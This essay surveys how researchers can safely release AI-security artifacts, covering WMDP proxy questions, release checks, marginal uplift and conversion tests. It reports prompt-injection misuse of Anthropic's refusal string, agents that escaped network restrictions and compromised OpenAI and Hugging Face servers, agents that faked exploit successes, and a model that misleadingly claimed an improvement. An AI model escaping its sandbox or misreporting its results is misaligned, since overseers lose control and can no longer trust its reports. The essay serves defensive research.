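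Researchers can change a single fact in a synthetic record and leave everything else alone, which gives them closely matched cases that real data would rarely provide. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, used this to test whether agents can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. They turned each harmful task into a set of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow but differ in how risky the request looks and whether the agent has permission. The agent can learn whether it has permission only from records it finds while working. GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. It apparently reacted more to how the request looked than to the records.

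The main criticism of these benchmarks is that their tasks are artificial. *ANCHOR* (2026) argues that people or language models often invent harmful tasks without basing them on documented harms, and it takes its own tasks from legal cases. This criticism applies to the stories but not to the fake tools, since researchers could easily build synthetic records around a real court case.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that test environments could become much more realistic without becoming significantly more dangerous. For example, researchers could isolate the agent and give it a harmless target to capture, as in a hacking competition. If this is right, current benchmarks lack some realism because of the effort it would take to add, not because adding it would be unsafe.

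### Proxy questions

A public test of what a model knows about weapons could itself help someone build one, because it lists questions with correct answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *The WMDP Benchmark* by using proxy questions, which are close to a dangerous subject but leave out the most dangerous parts. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Later papers use a smaller set. *ICCU* (2026), a study of how to make models withhold such knowledge, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

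The questions approach the hazardous knowledge in three ways:

- Precursors come earlier in the same line of work, such as published research that someone would need to understand before attempting something worse.
- Neighbours are on the same topic as sensitive material but are less hazardous.
- Components cover one part of a weapon, such as the mechanism that triggers a cyberweapon.

Specialists wrote the questions and flagged any they considered sensitive, and the team immediately removed those. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Outside lawyers helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls.

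Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and used them to test the proxy. They tested two models on the private and public questions before and after unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model. On the public biology questions, unlearning reduced one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each model's private score was similar to its public score both times.

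This is good evidence that the public biology questions can stand in for the private ones. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because both sets came from the same project and used multiple-choice questions, so a model that is good at guessing could do well on both.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the 1,273 biology questions. They then removed nearly a third of the questions, which three language models could guess from the answer choices alone, leaving 868.

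O'Brien and colleagues still found WMDP a useful proxy. They removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of several language models and used WMDP to check what the models had failed to learn. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. Because the questions were public, the researchers could also publish their tests, along with the code and models.

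Model developers continue to use WMDP in safety assessments, although high scores are now hard to interpret. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four open models, which range from 78% to 86% in biology and from 65% to 77% in chemistry. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), human experts score 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Because all four models beat the experts, the test doesn't help much to pick out the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues had warned that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly says that its chemistry results do not directly show whether one model would be more useful than another for misuse. A low score is more informative because it suggests that the model lacks the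 knowledge.

*SciHazard* (2026) criticises WMDP for testing only whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge. The questions in *SciHazard* are about how to overcome specific technical obstacles that a malicious person might face. They are probably closer to real misuse, and therefore likely to be more sensitive to publish.

Russinovich's defence shows that a model can still recall hazardous facts but often fail to write a procedure that works. WMDP tests recall with four-option multiple-choice questions, and the training did not reduce the models' scores on it beyond random variation. After an attack, however, most of the models gave fatally flawed instructions more than half the time.

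### Strings that trigger a refusal on purpose

Software that uses a commercial AI model has to handle refusals that come partway through an answer. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, published a harmless fixed string that made the company's Claude models refuse whenever a developer sent it. Developers could test their software with this string instead of writing a dangerous request, which might not trigger a refusal.

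Like the EICAR test file, the string contained nothing harmful and worked because the system was set up to recognize it. Developers could use it to check that their application detected the refusal and cleared the conversation before continuing, but not to test whether Claude would refuse a real dangerous request.

Attackers could also misuse the string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that it worked anywhere in the text Claude read. An attacker could hide it in a web page, a support ticket or a shared chat, and an application that read the text would stop working. If the application kept the string in its conversation history, every later request would fail too. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post, describes how someone placed it on a Wikipedia discussion page and stopped an automated program each time it fetched the page. This is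 a single account from the affected side, but it fits Frichette's explanation.

Anthropic had told developers to send the string as their prompt. Making it work only as the entire prompt might have prevented these attacks, much as EICAR limited what could follow its own test string. Frichette reports that Anthropic's string no longer worked by May 2026, and Anthropic has removed it from the page.

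The string that made Anthropic's service refuse would not work in an offline demonstrator, which has no connection to that service. Researchers can get the same effect by programming a stub target to return a refusal when it receives a string they choose. Other systems would not be programmed to react to that string, so it would be useless for disrupting them.

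## Which checks should a release pass before publication?

After researchers restrict the code and add stand-ins, they still need to confirm that the release package matches what they meant to build. Research projects accumulate logs, caches, old drafts and test accounts, any of which can reintroduce something the researchers removed.

There seems to be no standard set of checks for a demonstrator. The checks below come from ordinary software practice and the release policies of several research groups. The file list comes first because a scan can only find problems in the files it covers.

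| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every file, including the version history | Forgotten logs and drafts, and deleted files that survive in old versions | Dangerous material inside a file that belongs in the package |
| 2. Scan for secrets | Passwords and access keys in familiar formats | Unusual formats, and keys inside screenshots |
| 3. Search for leftover hazardous text | Exact copies of what the researchers removed | Rewordings, translations and encoded copies |
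| 4. Run the software with the network disabled | Hidden downloads and calls to outside services | Code that the test run never reaches |
| 5. Try to give it an outside target | Forgotten options and settings | What someone could do by editing the code |
| 6. Scan the code and its dependencies | Known weaknesses that could harm the user | Whether the software could harm anybody else |
| 7. Review licences and documentation | Missing permissions, labels and warnings | Statements that are present but false |
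| 8. Set a date for reassessment | Changes in what attackers could do with the release | Copies that people have already downloaded |

Researchers should run the checks on the exact archive they intend to publish, preferably on a clean computer and with a tester who did not write the code. If a check leads to a change, they need to repeat the earlier checks, because a fix can add files.

### Searching the files

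Suppose the group behind the invented email demonstrator copies its working folder into a public repository. The program now contains only the one fixed sentence, but the folder also holds a log of every hidden instruction the language model wrote, sorted by how often a real assistant obeyed it. The wording was the hardest part of the attack to replace, so the log would be more useful to an attacker than the program.

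Deleting the log may not be enough, because Git, the usual system for recording versions of code, keeps earlier versions. Anyone who downloads the repository can restore a deleted file. The simplest remedy is to copy the approved files into a new repository with no history.

A secret scanner then searches for text that looks like a password or an access key. If it finds a working key, the researchers should cancel the key as well as delete it, since someone may already have a copy.

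Scanners can miss credentials, so some researchers leave out whole classes of file. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) redacted by default. Their software tests AI agents on websites, code repositories and small browser tasks, and its raw records can contain the agent's login credentials. They excluded keys, cookies, saved browser sessions and unredacted logs of requests and replies. Instead, they published file lists, notes on what they had redacted, and hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents.

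Leaving session records out of a release by default is safer than relying on a scanner, which may miss a login cookie in an odd format. The drawback is that readers can't inspect the original records. With a published hash, somebody who has the original can confirm that it matches, but everyone else learns almost nothing. Researchers shouldn't publish the hash of a short password, because an attacker can find the password by hashing likely guesses. The policy mainly covers credentials. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards contains no password, so a demonstrator needs a similar default for hazardous text.

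For *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,740 Skills, of which 7,505 are malicious. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. The researchers treated every Skill as plain text and never ran its code, opened its links or followed its instructions. This protected their own computers and ruled out an accidental attack during the research, but it does not limit what a recipient can do with the files.

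Wang and colleagues published cleaned versions of the five malicious records that contained sensitive credentials. They state that the cleaned versions differ from the text used in their experiments, which helps anyone who repeats the experiments and gets slightly different results.

The published dataset contains the full text of the other 7,500 malicious Skills, including the commands and destinations that the paper's examples leave out. Most of this text came from collections that were already public, but the text of 186 Skills came from snapshots that earlier researchers supplied. The public versions of those snapshots had included only labels and other metadata. Developers of malware detectors need real samples, so there is a case for full release, but removing five sets of credentials does not turn the dataset into a demonstrator.

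In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf Skill scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless Skills. All three missed most of the malicious ones. Two detected 0% and 2.5% of them, and the third detected 25.3% but also flagged about half of the harmless Skills. A simple text classifier that the researchers had trained on Skills from other sources detected 95.6% of the malicious Skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The scanners might do better in normal use, because in this test they received only each Skill's main text and one ran without its language model.

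The classifier's errors are easier to tolerate in a release check, because a demonstrator may have only fifty files and someone can read thirty false alarms in an afternoon.

Researchers also have an advantage over any general scanner because they know what they removed. The email group can search the package for every instruction in the original log, then for distinctive phrases from the most successful ones. The search should include notebook outputs, compressed files and code comments, where old text tends to remain.

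### Trying to make it contact something

For the next check, the tester installs everything the software needs, disconnects the computer and runs every command in the documentation. If the program stops because it tried to download a model or call a commercial service, it does not work offline. Some programs continue after a failed connection, so the tester should record attempted connections as well as whether the program finishes.

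A successful offline run shows that the software can work without a network, but not that it would avoid using one if it were available. An exploit aimed at a server on the same computer would also pass this test.

The tester therefore also tries to redirect the software to a second computer, which the tester owns and has set up to record every incoming connection. The two computers share a network with no other machines. The tester puts the second computer's address wherever the program might accept one, such as command-line options, configuration files, environment variables, proxy settings and the input data.

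Editing the file that a computer uses to match names to addresses can also redirect a program without changing its code. For example, the attack code in the satellite-security capsule contains two fixed service names, and a tester could probably send its traffic elsewhere by giving either name a new address. If any connection reaches the second computer, the researchers should remove the network code or have the program call its stub target directly.

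This check covers the software as supplied. A tester who may also edit the code is running a conversion test, which measures how hard it is to rebuild the attack.

### Scanning code and dependencies

Code scanners look for risky patterns in a program, and dependency scanners look for known flaws in the outside software it needs. Rani and Rossow used the code scanner Semgrep and the dependency scanner Trivy in their survey of 1,388 artifacts from papers at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. The scanners produced 132,431 candidate findings, or about 95 per artifact.

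The most widespread type was unsafe deserialization, which appeared in 611 artifacts. Deserialization means turning a saved file back into data a program can use. With Python's pickle format, loading a file can also run any code its creator hid inside.

Many of these findings are harmless in context. Rani and Rossow reviewed five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types. They classified 138 of the 250 as false positives and 112, or 44.80%, as relevant to security. They found a plausible way for untrusted input to reach the flagged code in only ten cases. The other 102 relevant findings were unsafe habits worth correcting. Because the sample contains equal numbers of the most widespread types, 44.80% is not an estimate for all 132,431 findings, and it is an even less reliable guide to how many artifacts are dangerous.

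Two programs in the survey used pickle in almost the same way, but with very different risks. The first checks specification files and saves its work in a cache file next to each one. On the next run, it loads the cache, which runs any code hidden inside, and only then verifies the checksum. Research groups routinely share such files, so an attacker could publish one with a malicious cache beside it and take control of a user's computer. The second program also contained code for loading a cache, but never called it in normal use.

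Scanners can't tell these cases apart, and reviewing thousands of findings takes a long time. Rani and Rossow built SAFE to do this with a language model. It works as follows:

1. SAFE receives one scanner finding, with the flagged code and its location.
2. The model searches the artifact with up to 20 read-only tools, which can open files, trace where the program uses a piece of code, and check whether it really uses a dependency. SAFE never runs the artifact.
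3. The model decides whether an outsider could control the input, whether the flagged code runs in normal use, what the code is for, and what else an attack would require.
4. It labels the finding as a false positive, a recommended improvement or a realistic risk, and gives its evidence and a suggested fix. In a simpler mode, it only decides whether the finding is relevant to security.

The researchers tested SAFE with three models on the 250 findings they had already reviewed. The counts in the last two columns follow from their published percentages.

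| Model | Correct on whether a finding is relevant | Realistic risks found, out of 10 | Other findings labelled as realistic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.4% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 88.8% | 9 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 59.6% | 2 | 1 |

SAFE's headline score of 94.4% is impressive, given that calling every finding irrelevant would score 55.2%. But with the same model, it missed six of the ten findings that mattered most. GPT-5.6 looks like the better choice before a release because its six false alarms would take little effort to check, although ten cases are too few to be confident. Claude Sonnet 5 cost only about 23 cents per finding, or roughly $22 for an artifact with the average number of findings.

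SAFE can only assess what the two scanners report, and Rani and Rossow warn that nobody should treat an unflagged artifact as certified safe.

A more basic limit for demonstrators is that the survey and SAFE measure danger to people who run the code, not misuse against others. Rani and Rossow assume an attacker who supplies input to the software but doesn't change it.

In one of SAFE's own cases, the artifact simulates a worm that spreads between AI systems through malicious prompts. SAFE had to decide whether a flaw in a networking library put users of the simulation at risk. The task did not include assessing whether someone could release the worm.

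This check can therefore pass a well-written attack tool and fail a harmless demonstrator that uses an old library. A dependency scanner also won't flag an attack framework among the dependencies unless the framework has a known flaw. The file list is a better place to catch such a framework.

### Documentation and the PromptLock incident

Documentation should explain what the software is for, where to run it, what the researchers removed and whom to contact about a problem. The licence review covers anything in the package that other people made. Wang and colleagues sensibly did not assume that they could republish a file just because it was publicly accessible.

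The documentation also has to stay with the files. A research paper explained PromptLock, New York University's ransomware prototype, but the team had not clearly labelled the copies that ESET found on VirusTotal in late August 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, the program contained fixed prompts and used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts as it ran. The researchers had to contact ESET and point to their paper, which they had published only the week before (The Hacker News, 2025).

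Accounts of ESET's mistake differ. iTnews reported that the company thought the files were working ransomware made by malicious actors. But according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), ESET's researchers had already written that the program appeared to be a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. ESET seems to have misjudged who made the program, but its assessment of how finished it was seems roughly right.

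A documentation review would have been the most useful check if the team had applied it to every file that left the laboratory, not only to the final release. VirusTotal shares uploaded files with security companies, so uploading a program there is a form of publication. If the program had contained the project's name and a contact address, ESET could probably have settled the question with one email. The technical checks would not have helped, because neither a scan for secrets nor a run without a network would detect a missing label.

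A criminal could copy the label into real malware, much as a worm writer once copied the EICAR test string, so a label doesn't prove where a file came from. The team could also have listed the hashes of its test files on a university web page, so that anyone who found an unaltered copy could confirm its origin.

### Deciding what to release, and when to look again

The technical checks give researchers facts about the package, and somebody still has to decide whether those facts justify publication. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, provide a checklist for this decision. Their software reproduces published attacks on image generators, and they set out six steps for reviewing each artifact before release:

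- **Purpose:** Identify how the artifact helps others to reproduce results or audit safety.
- **Misuse:** Assess harmful inputs, attack methods that transfer to other systems, automated targeting, secrets and instructions that are ready to use.
- **Sanitization:** Remove risky content and unnecessary automation, while testing that others can still verify the work.
- **Access:** Choose public, restricted or withheld release, depending on the remaining risk and the available safeguards.
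- **Documentation:** Check licences, institutional requirements and providers' terms, and record the intended use, limitations, remaining risks and a contact for reports.
- **Reassessment:** Return to the decision when capabilities, policies or misuse change.

It helps to check each file's purpose first, because the release can leave out any file that nobody needs to verify the research. It is also useful to check the sanitization, because it is easy to remove so much that the package no longer demonstrates anything.

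The checklist contains no thresholds and doesn't say who should decide, so two careful teams could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same attack. Sheng and colleagues plan to publish their core software and evaluation code, and to screen the runnable attacks separately, cleaning up the high-risk ones or restricting them to verified academics. This is still a plan, so it doesn't yet show how well the checklist works.

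The triggers for reassessment depend on somebody noticing a change, so a fixed review date is a useful backup. It should probably be soon, because coding assistants are improving quickly and a withheld part that takes a week to rebuild today may take an hour next year. Six months seems a reasonable first interval for any release whose safety depends on such a part being hard to rebuild.

Researchers who reassess a release after publication can't recall the copies other people have made. In Rani and Rossow's survey, 71.1% of the GitHub repositories had at least one fork, a copy under somebody else's account. The Zenodo records averaged 1,283 downloads, although some of these may have come from evaluation committees. Two other Zenodo records had become permanently unavailable, so an original can be removed, but removing it doesn't delete the copies. Researchers can release more later, so when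 they are unsure about a component, it makes sense to leave it out of the first version.

### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

Readers usually can't see whether researchers carried out any of these checks. They have to rely on what the authors declare.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that appears with the paper. Question 11 is about safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The guidelines list usage rules, restricted access and safety filters as possible safeguards. NeurIPS acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult, and encourages authors to "make a best faith effort".

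The answer "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risk, and its authors decide this themselves. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) gives this answer for a public platform with 12 methods of attacking AI models that interpret physical scenes, such as traffic or a robot's workspace. Its stated reasons are that the attack methods were already public and that it releases no new attack capabilities or pre-trained models.

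The first part is a reasonable argument about marginal uplift, but the second is more debatable. The platform includes a new component that analyzes a scene and generates a plausible wrong answer for the attacks to target, such as a mistaken prediction of what a vehicle will do next. It also puts all 12 methods behind a common interface, which may save an attacker some work. These additions may well be harmless, but an explanation of why would be more informative than "not applicable".

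This is partly because of the question's wording. It mentions data and models, with pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, but not attack code. An author could release a working attack tool and reasonably conclude that the question doesn't apply, so Lou and colleagues may have answered it correctly as written.

NeurIPS (2026) has since required authors who submit datasets to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to describe, in a standard machine-readable format, how they created the data, its limitations and its intended use. Software can easily detect a missing description but can't verify that a description is true.

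The declarations are still useful because they are public and others can dispute them. They would be more useful if authors also had to list the checks they ran, the version they tested and what they found.

### Writing the result as a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used them for years. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* applies the idea to AI. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and an inability argument is an argument that a system isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. The template concerns cyberattacks and has three stages:

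1. Divide the overall risk into specific risk models, each with an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. One example is an AI system that helps a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The argument can concentrate on the easiest of these, because a system that fails at them is very unlikely to manage harder ones.
2. Represent each risk model with proxy tasks, in this case hacking exercises, and justify the choice with expert opinion or baseline experiments.
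3. Choose evaluations for those tasks, and explain why the results are sufficient evidence.

AISI sets this out in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which makes it easier to see exactly where two people disagree.

The same structure suits a demonstrator, with one change. AISI's argument is about what an AI system can do, but anyone can edit a demonstrator, so the claim has to be about what a person could do with it. It should specify that person's skills, tools and time.

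The invented email group might make this claim: "Someone with a coding assistant but no security training could not use this release to build, within two days, a tool that makes a commercial email assistant forward private messages." The group would then divide it into smaller claims and list the evidence and possible defeaters beside each one. Defeaters are facts that would undermine the claim even if the evidence is accurate.

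| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The package contains no hidden instruction that works on a real assistant | A complete file list, a new repository without history, and a search for every instruction in the original log | A reworded instruction survives in a comment |
| The program as supplied cannot reach a real mailbox | No attempted connections in a run without a network, and no contact with the second computer | The testers overlooked a setting |
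| Adding email code does not produce a working attack | A conversion test lasting two days | The testers were less skilled or less determined than a real attacker |
| The claims will remain true until the next review | A review date six months away, and a named person to carry it out | A much better coding assistant appears next month |

AISI describes similar weaknesses in its own argument. An evaluation may miss some of what a system can do, the system may deliberately underperform, or the threshold for unacceptable danger may be set at the wrong level. A scripted assistant can't underperform on purpose, but human testers may not try very hard, and the group's two-day limit is somewhat arbitrary.

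AISI says confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. The email group's claim would be fairly secure if its testers had made almost no progress after two days. If they had needed only another hour, the group would be unwise to rely on the claim, because a slightly better tester or coding assistant could have succeeded.

The template is a proof of concept and covers only part of a safety case. AISI notes that a full safety case would also consider the organisation, including its safety culture and whether staff have suitable training. PromptLock shows why this matters, since the trouble began with an upload during routine testing.

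When the group finds a defeater it can't rule out, it can remove the component involved or narrow its claim. For instance, it can't test every email assistant, so it can't know that its fixed sentence would fail on all of them. It could instead claim that the sentence failed on the five assistants it tried, and name their versions.

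## Can someone rebuild the attack from what was released?

Suppose the email group's demonstrator passes every check, but the group then publishes its ten most successful hidden instructions in an appendix to its paper. The demonstrator's files are still harmless, but an attacker can copy the hardest part of the attack from the paper.

Attackers can combine a demonstrator with other public material, such as the paper, talks about it, and earlier code by other researchers. They can also use AI coding agents to read all of this and write what is missing. Nobody can therefore judge a demonstrator's safety from its files alone. Public material can also make a release less worrying, because the release may add very little if people can already carry out the attack with a public tool.

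### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the chance that an attacker succeeds with the artifact, minus the chance that the same attacker succeeds without it on the same budget:

marginal uplift = P(success with the artifact) − P(success without the artifact)

The budget covers time, money and computing power. It has to be the same for attackers with and without the artifact, because an attacker with enough of all three can often build the attack without the artifact.

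In this invented example, the email group recruits 160 people who have a coding assistant but no security training. It splits them into four groups of 40, gives each group different materials, and asks everyone to make a real email assistant forward private messages. It counts how many people have succeeded after two days and again after two weeks.

| What the testers receive | Success within two days | Success within two weeks |
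|---|---|---|
| Only what was public before the paper | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The same, plus the paper | 12 of 40 (30%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| The same, plus the paper and the demonstrator | 14 of 40 (35%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| The same, plus the paper and the original tool | 36 of 40 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |

For someone who already has the paper, the demonstrator's marginal uplift is 5 percentage points at both the two-day and two-week deadlines. The original tool's is 60 points at two days but only 20 at two weeks. Withholding the tool therefore hinders an attacker in a hurry much more than a patient one.

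The choice of baseline matters as much as the deadline. Compared with what was public before the paper, the paper and demonstrator together raise the two-day success rate by 25 percentage points, 20 from the paper and 5 from the demonstrator. If the group reported only the demonstrator's 5 points, it would describe its software accurately but leave out most of the effect of publishing.

These results would also disprove the group's earlier claim that such a person could not build the attack within two days, since 14 of 40 did. The low marginal uplift means only that the demonstrator was not the main reason they succeeded.

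Forty testers per group is also too few to measure a 5-point difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +25 points, so the demonstrator might give no help or a lot. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 670 testers per group. Recruiting that many people for two days each is impractical. Running 670 attempts with an AI agent would cost about $2,700 at $4 each, a typical cost in recent studies, but the result would describe that agent and not human attackers.

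### How to run a conversion test

In a conversion test, someone tries to turn the demonstrator back into a working attack within a fixed budget. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Define success before anyone starts. For the email group, it could mean that a real assistant forwards a planted message in at least three of ten tries. Fooling the scripted assistant would not count.
2. Build a closed laboratory. The researchers own every target, the mailboxes contain only planted data, and the network has no route outside except, if necessary, to the provider of the agent's language model.
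3. Choose testers who did not work on the original tool. They should include people who match the attacker in the claim, and at least one strong coding agent.
4. Assign the testers to groups at random, with the same budget and different materials. One group should get the original tool, because if even that group fails, the other groups' failures mean little.
5. Repeat the agents' attempts, and have a person check every apparent success.
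6. Publish the success rates, budgets and software versions, but keep any working attack out of the release.

The laboratory needs particular care when an agent does the testing. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were looking for solutions to a benchmark. They used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get past network restrictions and compromised servers belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

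Reduced safeguards are still the right choice for this test. A commercial model may refuse to help with an attack, which would make the demonstrator look harder to convert than it is. Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiments in *ExploitGym*, a test of whether agents can write exploits, with safeguards disabled under the model companies' trusted-access programmes. Attackers can't join those programmes, but they can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A test with today's best closed model therefore roughly indicates what anyone might be able to do in about half a year, which fits a six-month review date.

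The budget is harder to choose. *NICE* (2026), which had agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities, allowed 90 minutes, 400 calls to a language model, 5 million tokens and $2 for each vulnerability. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) set limits of $5 and 45 minutes for similar work, although its most expensive success in earlier trials had cost $6. In its main experiment, 198 failures came from running out of money or time, about 80% of them from running out of money. Limits like these are sensible for processing hundreds of vulnerabilities cheaply. In a conversion test, they could make a release look safer than it is, since an attacker with a valuable target would spend more than $5. A few hundred dollars per attempt would be more realistic.

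More time does not always help an agent. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to ten hours to reproduce each of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the first run, every success by the stronger model came within 34 minutes. Starting again helped more, as the model reproduced 56 flaws in the first run and 52 in the second, but 63 in at least one of the two. Further attempts at the remaining flaws added only one more.

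Somebody has to check the successes that agents report, because agents sometimes fake them. In four of Pu and colleagues' cases, the agent used a debugger to tamper with the running kernel and produce a fake crash. When Ullah and colleagues' agents could not install a program, they sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that. An agent in a conversion test could similarly write its own vulnerable email assistant and report that the attack works.

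### Rebuilding attacks from a description

No one seems to have published a test of whether an offline demonstrator can be converted into a working attack, so the best evidence comes from agents that rebuild attacks from other public material. Sheng and colleagues report that their agent system, CIPHER, reproduced eleven published attack methods, four of them from the papers' text alone, with a mean error of 3.3 percentage points.

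Research on known software vulnerabilities shows in more detail what agents need to rebuild an attack. When a vendor fixes a flaw, the public usually gets a short description and often the repaired code, but whoever found the flaw may keep the exploit private. An agent starting from this material is in much the same position as someone with a paper and a demonstrator.

Ullah and colleagues tested their agents on 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025. For each one, the agents had to install the vulnerable software, write an exploit, and write a second program to confirm that the exploit worked. They succeeded with 428 (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. Similar work had taken people much longer. An earlier team spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux vulnerabilities, about ten hours each.

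The researchers then took 15 vulnerabilities that the agents had reproduced reliably and removed some of the public information:

| Information available to the agents | Vulnerabilities reproduced |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| No security advisory or example exploit | 11 of 15 |
| No repaired code | 10 of 15 |
| Only the short description | 9 of 15 |

By this measure, the extra information has a marginal uplift of 40 percentage points over the description. The figure is rough because the researchers used only 15 cases and chose them for being easy. Even so, a one- or two-sentence description was enough for most of them.

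The main experiment gives less clear evidence on whether a published example exploit helps. Among the 25 most common types of weakness, the agents reproduced 56% of the vulnerabilities with an example and 43% of those without. But about half of all 841 vulnerabilities had no example, and these made up 54% of the successes, which suggests that the examples did not help. The two groups may differ in other ways, so neither comparison is as useful as the small experiment.

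Pu and colleagues gave their agent only the repaired code and the programmer's note explaining the change, with no internet access. The agent succeeded 56 times in the first run, spending an average of 19 minutes and $4 on each flaw, including those where it failed. It did nearly as well on flaws fixed after its model's training data ended (52%) as on earlier ones (59%), so it was probably not just remembering published exploits.

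The agent succeeded with 6 of 8 flaws when the programmers' note explained how to trigger the problem, 44 of 79 when the note only mentioned that there was one, and 6 of 13 when it did not mention a problem. The groups of 8 and 13 are too small to give reliable percentages, but the last result is still a warning to anyone who plans to publish an attack's code with the explanation removed.

Success in this study meant crashing the kernel, which is far short of controlling it. Bursztein and colleagues measured the next stage by giving agents an input that triggers a flaw and asking them to extend it into a working exploit. The two strongest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on 157 (17%) and 120 (13%) of 898 flaws. The two studies used different flaws and models, so their rates can't be combined, but turning a crash into a usable attack is much harder than causing the crash.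 A demonstrator that stops at a crash therefore withholds a valuable part of the attack. The attack code in the satellite capsule goes further than a crash, since it can already write its marker on the vulnerable server.

Agents also do badly on some kinds of software. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agent systems on 80 real web vulnerabilities. The agents handled flaws in simple libraries well, but consistently failed when the target had several connected parts and a login, and did poorly with incomplete information. Ullah and colleagues found a similar pattern, with success rates of 73% for libraries, 45% for web applications and 18% for desktop programs. Both studies date from 2025, so current agents probably fail less often.

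In Ullah and colleagues' study, the software around the model mattered a great deal. A single agent using OpenAI's o3 model reproduced none of the 15 easy vulnerabilities, while their full system, in which several agents planned, acted and criticised each other's work, reproduced them all. A few months later, Pu and colleagues' single agent, using a newer model, succeeded with more than half of its kernel flaws, although it had an easier start because ordinary software prepared the vulnerable system for it. Still, researchers should not count on an attacker lacking a good agent system, especially as Ullah and colleagues have published theirs.

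### Does hiding the idea protect more than hiding the code?

All of these agents knew roughly what they were looking for, unlike those in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). In that test, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, asked two models to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

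GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model misleadingly claimed that it had.

As a rough ranking, hiding the idea behind an attack is probably more important than hiding the code, since an agent without the idea has to find it and then still write the code. Agents often rebuild an attack from a description, but here they got almost nowhere without one. The Epoch study is weaker support for this ranking than it first appears.

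In the study, agents that knew the idea behind SDPO also struggled to rebuild it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. The study did not compare hiding an idea with hiding code, but for this technique, at least, withholding the code would have given some protection even after the idea was public.

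SDPO is also a training method, and attacks are probably easier for an agent to find by trial and error. Testing a training method takes hours of expensive computing, and the scores vary by chance. Both of Epoch's original agents exploited that variation by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score better. An attacker can often see within minutes whether an attack worked. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on a similar experiment, notes that agents have been making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and it is usually easy to verify that you have broken into a system. The attacker also may not need to match the original. Getting 15% of the benefit is disappointing for a training method, but an attack that works 15% as often may be good enough if each attempt costs a few cents.

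Hiding an idea is also difficult in practice. Ullah and colleagues' agents needed only a short description for 9 of the 15 easy cases, and a paper's title and abstract may reveal as much. A demonstrator reveals more, because its purpose is to show how the attack works. Researchers who need to keep the idea secret would have to restrict access to the demonstrator or not release it.

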